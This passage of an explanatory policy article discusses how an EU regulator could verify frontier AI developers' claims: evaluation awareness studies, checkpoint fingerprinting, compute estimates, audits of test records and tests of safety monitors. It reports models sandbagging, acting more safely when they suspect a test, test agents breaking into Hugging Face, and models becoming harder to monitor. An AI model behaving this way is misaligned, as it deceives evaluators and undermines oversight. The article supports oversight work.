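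The study applies more directly to a dishonest developer, who could train a model to do badly on a regulator's tests. A model can also do badly by accident, when a developer tries to erase dangerous knowledge but only hides it. In either case, a test through an ordinary interface could be falsely reassuring, and the regulator would have no good way of knowing.

### Evaluation awareness

A model may also behave better in a test because it can tell it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at LASR Labs and UK AISI, measured how well models can tell tests from real use. The researchers collected 746 records of AI models at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models to say which were which.

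The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test record as more likely to come from a test than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would give 50%. The 12 models scored between 76% and 89%, and the newest model scored highest in each of the three closed families (Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google's).

These figures measure what models can do when asked directly. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit on what the models would notice unprompted, but this assumes that the models answer honestly, which nobody has checked. The real records came from public collections and may not resemble a company's own traffic. The style of the model that produced a record also affected the scores, enough to change the ranking of the sorting models.

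A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so counting unprompted mentions gives only a lower limit on how often models recognise tests. Li and colleagues cite two such measurements. Apollo Research found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being in a test in up to a third of runs designed to reveal scheming. Anthropic reported that the share of cases in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test rose from 20% to 80% during training.

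The effect of this awareness on models' behaviour is less clear. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that control a simulated robot. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes where its reasoning suggested it suspected a test, and in 39% of the other hazardous episodes. The other two open-weight models in the comparison also acted unsafely less often when they seemed to suspect a test. If the difference is real, its effect depends on how often a model is suspicious. If a model with DeepSeek's two rates suspected a test in 80% of test episodes and never in real ones, it would act unsafely in 27% of hazardous test episodes and 39% of hazardous real ones.

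But the episodes that made the model suspicious may have differed in other ways, and *SayDo* finds no systematic influence of awareness on outcomes. In one episode, a model reasoned that it was probably being tested and that the correct behaviour might be to refuse. It then decided the testers probably wanted the job done, and did the job.

Two other studies argue against relying on a single rate of evaluation awareness. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) covers 37 open models and concludes that claims based on safety benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness was measured. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) finds that a model's behaviour varies with what it believes about the test, and links compliance to the belief that the test measures capability. A model with that belief may help with a request it would refuse if it thought the test was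 of its morals.

A regulator should therefore trust a good result less when the model recognised the test in most of its runs, especially if the test measured behaviour. A bad result remains almost as credible, since the model still did what its instructions forbade. Recognising the test affects capability results mainly if the model also had some tendency to underperform.

Li and colleagues want developers to publish a measure of awareness next to each safety result, and the AI Office could easily ask for one. Researchers have also found internal signals associated with awareness, and in several studies changing those signals changed how safely the models behaved. With access to the weights, an evaluator could run the same test with the signals turned down and compare the results. But different kinds of awareness have different effects, so turning them all down at once wouldn't necessarily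 produce the behaviour that real users get.

### Is the tested model the released one?

Even a perfect test applies only to the version of the model that the testers had, running with particular instructions and tools. Before a release, testers usually get a *checkpoint*, a copy of the model saved during development. For instance, UK AISI's alignment tests in November 2025 used a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5.

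To gain time, the institute has considered doing most of its testing on "proxy" models that are available earlier and are similar enough to the final one. In 2024 it said that how to define "similar enough" was an open scientific question. In its 2026 results, a later version of Mythos Preview completed the industrial range that the first version had failed, so a regulator who applied the first result to the later version would have missed a serious danger.

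Capability tests also use a version without safeguards, which the company doesn't sell. The institute asks for both versions, and a regulator needs to confirm that they come from the same underlying model. Otherwise a company could, by mistake or on purpose, submit a weak model without safeguards for testing and sell a stronger one with them.

A model's behaviour also depends on its instructions. In UK AISI's simulation, adding one sentence about scope made Astra's attacks much rarer. Companies add standing instructions, called a *system prompt*, to every conversation, and can rewrite them in an afternoon without changing the weights. Deleting such a sentence would greatly change how often the same model misbehaved.

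Part of this problem has a simple technical solution. A *cryptographic hash* is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a file, and changing a single number in the file produces a completely different one. Testers could record the fingerprint of the weights they examined, and an inspector with access to the company's servers could check whether the servers run the same file. The EU's rules allow the Commission to ask for that access.

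The fingerprint shows whether anything has changed but not whether the change matters. Companies often run a compressed copy of a model to save money, and its fingerprint would differ even if it behaved almost identically. The regulator would then have to repeat some of the tests on the version in use. It could also, without the company's cooperation, send the same questions to the public product every week and look for a sudden change in the answers. It would have to replace some of the questions from time to time, because otherwise the company might recognise them.

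### Models that never leave the company

Nobody outside a company may be able to use its most capable model. Such a model can still do harm. In July, for example, agents from an internal OpenAI test broke into Hugging Face's systems.

La Gazette France's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?* reports that four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, one of the AI Act's main architects, want to close gaps in the law. They complained that the Act does not apply to research, development or testing and so leaves Europeans exposed to "dangerous experiments". The Commission disputes this, but even by its interpretation, the Act applies to testing only once a loss of control affects the EU market.

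The AI Office could therefore act after an escape, but it would have trouble learning beforehand what a company is running internally and with what precautions. Companies must notify the Commission of advanced models under development, but the Commission can't easily tell when a company has left one out.

Getting access to a model is difficult even when everybody knows it exists. The American government had restricted the distribution of Mythos outside the United States, and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, could test the model only after months of negotiation. A European official expects this to happen again. Benifei also worries that the AI Office may lack the capacity to apply the law.

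An inspector could look for an undeclared model by comparing the computing power a company owns or rents with what its declared models account for. A large gap would be worth asking about but would not prove much, since companies also use a lot of computing power on failed experiments. Employees are probably a better source. WSOC-TV's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* reports that the Commission reserves the right to interview company staff during investigations and has launched a tool for workers to report illegal conduct confidentially. A single employee can settle the question by disclosing an undeclared model, but even many employees' silence would not rule one out, because they may not know about it.

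### Checking what providers say

Much of the information a regulator receives is what the company says about itself. The statements that matter most for testing cover how much computing power went into training, what the company's internal tests found, how secure the model weights are, and whether monitoring works.

**Training compute.** EU law presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, so a company has a reason to report a figure below that. A regulator can estimate the total in two ways:

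> calculations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

> calculations ≈ chips × maximum calculations per second × share of the maximum achieved × seconds

*Parameters* are the numbers that make up the weights. Training a hypothetical model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would require about 1.2 × 10²⁵ calculations. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ calculations a second and running at 40% of that speed, could do them in about 35 days.

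The first estimate comes from the weights and the data records, and the second from the data centre's logs and electricity bills. To understate the total, a company would have to falsify both sets of records consistently. The first estimate uses a rule of thumb for the main stage of training, which misses much of the work in later stages such as reinforcement learning. Neither estimate includes chips that the company rented elsewhere and didn't mention.

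A regulator can check a company's internal test results most directly by running the test again on the same checkpoint, with the same prompts, tools and budget. Outside testers already run their own tests on many models, but this doesn't reproduce the company's tests. If the results differ, the testing conditions could be the cause, and only the company's full records would show which conditions differed. METR relied on scores from OpenAI that it had not reproduced.

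Reading a sample of those records takes less work. If a company has wrongly graded 5% of its test runs, an inspector who picks 60 at random has about a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the errors. If the error rate is 1%, the chance falls to 45%. The inspector must choose the sample and know that the records are complete. To help show that they are, the company could give the regulator a digital fingerprint of its logs on the day of each test, so that the regulator could detect any later deletion or edit. This would not reveal a test that the company ran on a machine whose logs it never fingerprinted.

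**Security.** An inspector can check who has access to the weights, read reports of past intrusions, and hire people to try to break in. UK AISI pays for regular attempts to break into its own development systems, and gives staff access to sensitive material only if they need it. Like a failed capability test, a failed break-in is weak evidence, because a hostile state may have better hackers and more time than the inspector. In August 2026, the AI Office sent companies questions about theft of weights. The answers will have described the companies' security rather than tested it.

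A regulator can test a monitor by having an agent misbehave in a known way and checking whether the monitor raises an alarm. UK AISI has done this kind of work, publishing a study of monitors that look for sabotage by coding agents in December 2025 and describing early lessons from attacking frontier AI companies' internal monitors in July 2026. Such a test measures how well a monitor catches the misbehaviour that the testers thought of. It is weaker evidence of how well the monitor would catch new kinds of misbehaviour, or misbehaviour by the next model, which may write down less of its reasoning. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

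### Proof without disclosure

Companies might accept more verification if they could prove a claim without revealing the confidential information behind it. Some AI chips can already issue a signed statement of which software they are running. In principle, a chip could certify that it had run a model with a particular fingerprint on the regulator's questions, without showing the regulator the weights. Chips could also keep tamper-resistant records of how much computing they had done, which would help regulators check claims about training.

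Another idea is a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A company could use one to show that a given answer came from the model it had registered. Producing such a proof takes far more computing than running the model, so it would suit a few spot checks better than a long agent test.

Both ideas are still proposals in the regulation of frontier models, and there is no public sign that any government has relied on either. A certificate that a particular model gave a particular answer would confirm which model was tested, but not whether it was sandbagging, because deliberately bad answers would receive the same certificate.

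The more ordinary methods of verification are already in use. Outside testers have run their own tests, METR and Redwood Research have read company records on site after an incident, UK AISI has tested companies' monitors by attacking them, and the Commission has sent written questions. The Commission also has legal powers to take a model's weights or interview staff, but it has not publicly used them on a frontier developer.

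### The open letter of November 2026

In November 2026 three civil society groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, sent an open letter to the European Council, which is made up of the leaders of EU member states. Two members of the European Parliament, Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper, and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell joined them. Uuk, whose newsletter the Future of Life Institute publishes, summarises the letter's main demands.

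The signatories argue that the most demanding duties under the AI Act depend on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to check these declarations, such as those about compute use and evaluation results. They also want the Commission to follow up its information requests by using its other powers, including evaluations, fines and removal from the market. Finally, they want it to support a Canadian proposal for an international board on AI.

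Providers have good reason to be cautious about giving outsiders access. A company's training methods and private tests may be worth billions to a competitor, and outside evaluators may later work for one. Security is an even stronger reason, because wider access to a model's weights makes theft more likely, and a company can't recall stolen weights.

The European Commission's regulation addresses the first concern fairly well. It requires the Commission to protect the business secrets it obtains, and gives companies no general right to withhold them from an evaluation. The Commission can dismiss an expert whose security is inadequate. If its file on one company contains another company's secrets, the Commission can black them out, and in exceptional cases it can withhold them even from the first company's outside lawyers and experts. Those lawyers and experts must tell the Commission if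 they start working for a company in the same market during the investigation or within three years after it.

Confidentiality rules do not stop hackers, though, so the second concern depends on how the regulator works. If inspectors use the company's own machines and take away only results, the company has some control over what they see. This makes it important for inspectors to have a fingerprint of the weights and to choose samples freely.

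The letter's two examples seem well chosen, because a regulator can check both without copying the weights. The AI Office could estimate training compute from logs and bills, and it could rerun a few of a company's tests on the company's premises. The office probably doesn't have enough staff to do this for every model, but a handful of thorough inspections a year would give all companies a reason to report accurately if they don't know which claims the office will check.

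Verification by a government would also require the public to trust the regulator instead of the company. An article for the Federation of American Scientists objects that outsiders cannot check the classified American scheme. The AI Office could avoid much of that criticism by publishing which claims it had checked, how it had checked them, and which it had taken on trust.

### What evidence is available for each claim

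| Claim | Evidence a regulator can obtain | Doubt that remains |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do a dangerous task | One success that testers have checked for cheating | Whether it would work against real defences |
| The model can't do it | Failures by skilled testers with large budgets, who also retrained the model | Better elicitation, untested tasks and later improvements |
| The model does not sandbag | Scores before and after training on correct examples | Tasks for which nobody has a correct example |
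| The model behaves well unsupervised | Simulations, with a measure of how often the model recognised them | Behaviour when the model doesn't suspect a test |
| The released model is the tested one | Fingerprints of the weights, and repeat tests on the public product | Changes to instructions and tools between checks |
| The company has no undeclared model | Notifications, computing records, interviews and whistleblowers | A model that few employees know about |
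| Training used the stated amount of computing | Size of the model and its data, chip logs and electricity bills | Later stages of training, and chips rented elsewhere |
| Internal test results are accurate | Repeat tests and a random sample of records | Tests that the company ran and did not record |
| The weights are secure | Access records and attempted break-ins | Attackers with more skill or time |
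| Monitoring catches misbehaviour | Planted misbehaviour that the monitor should detect | New kinds of misbehaviour, and models that write down less |
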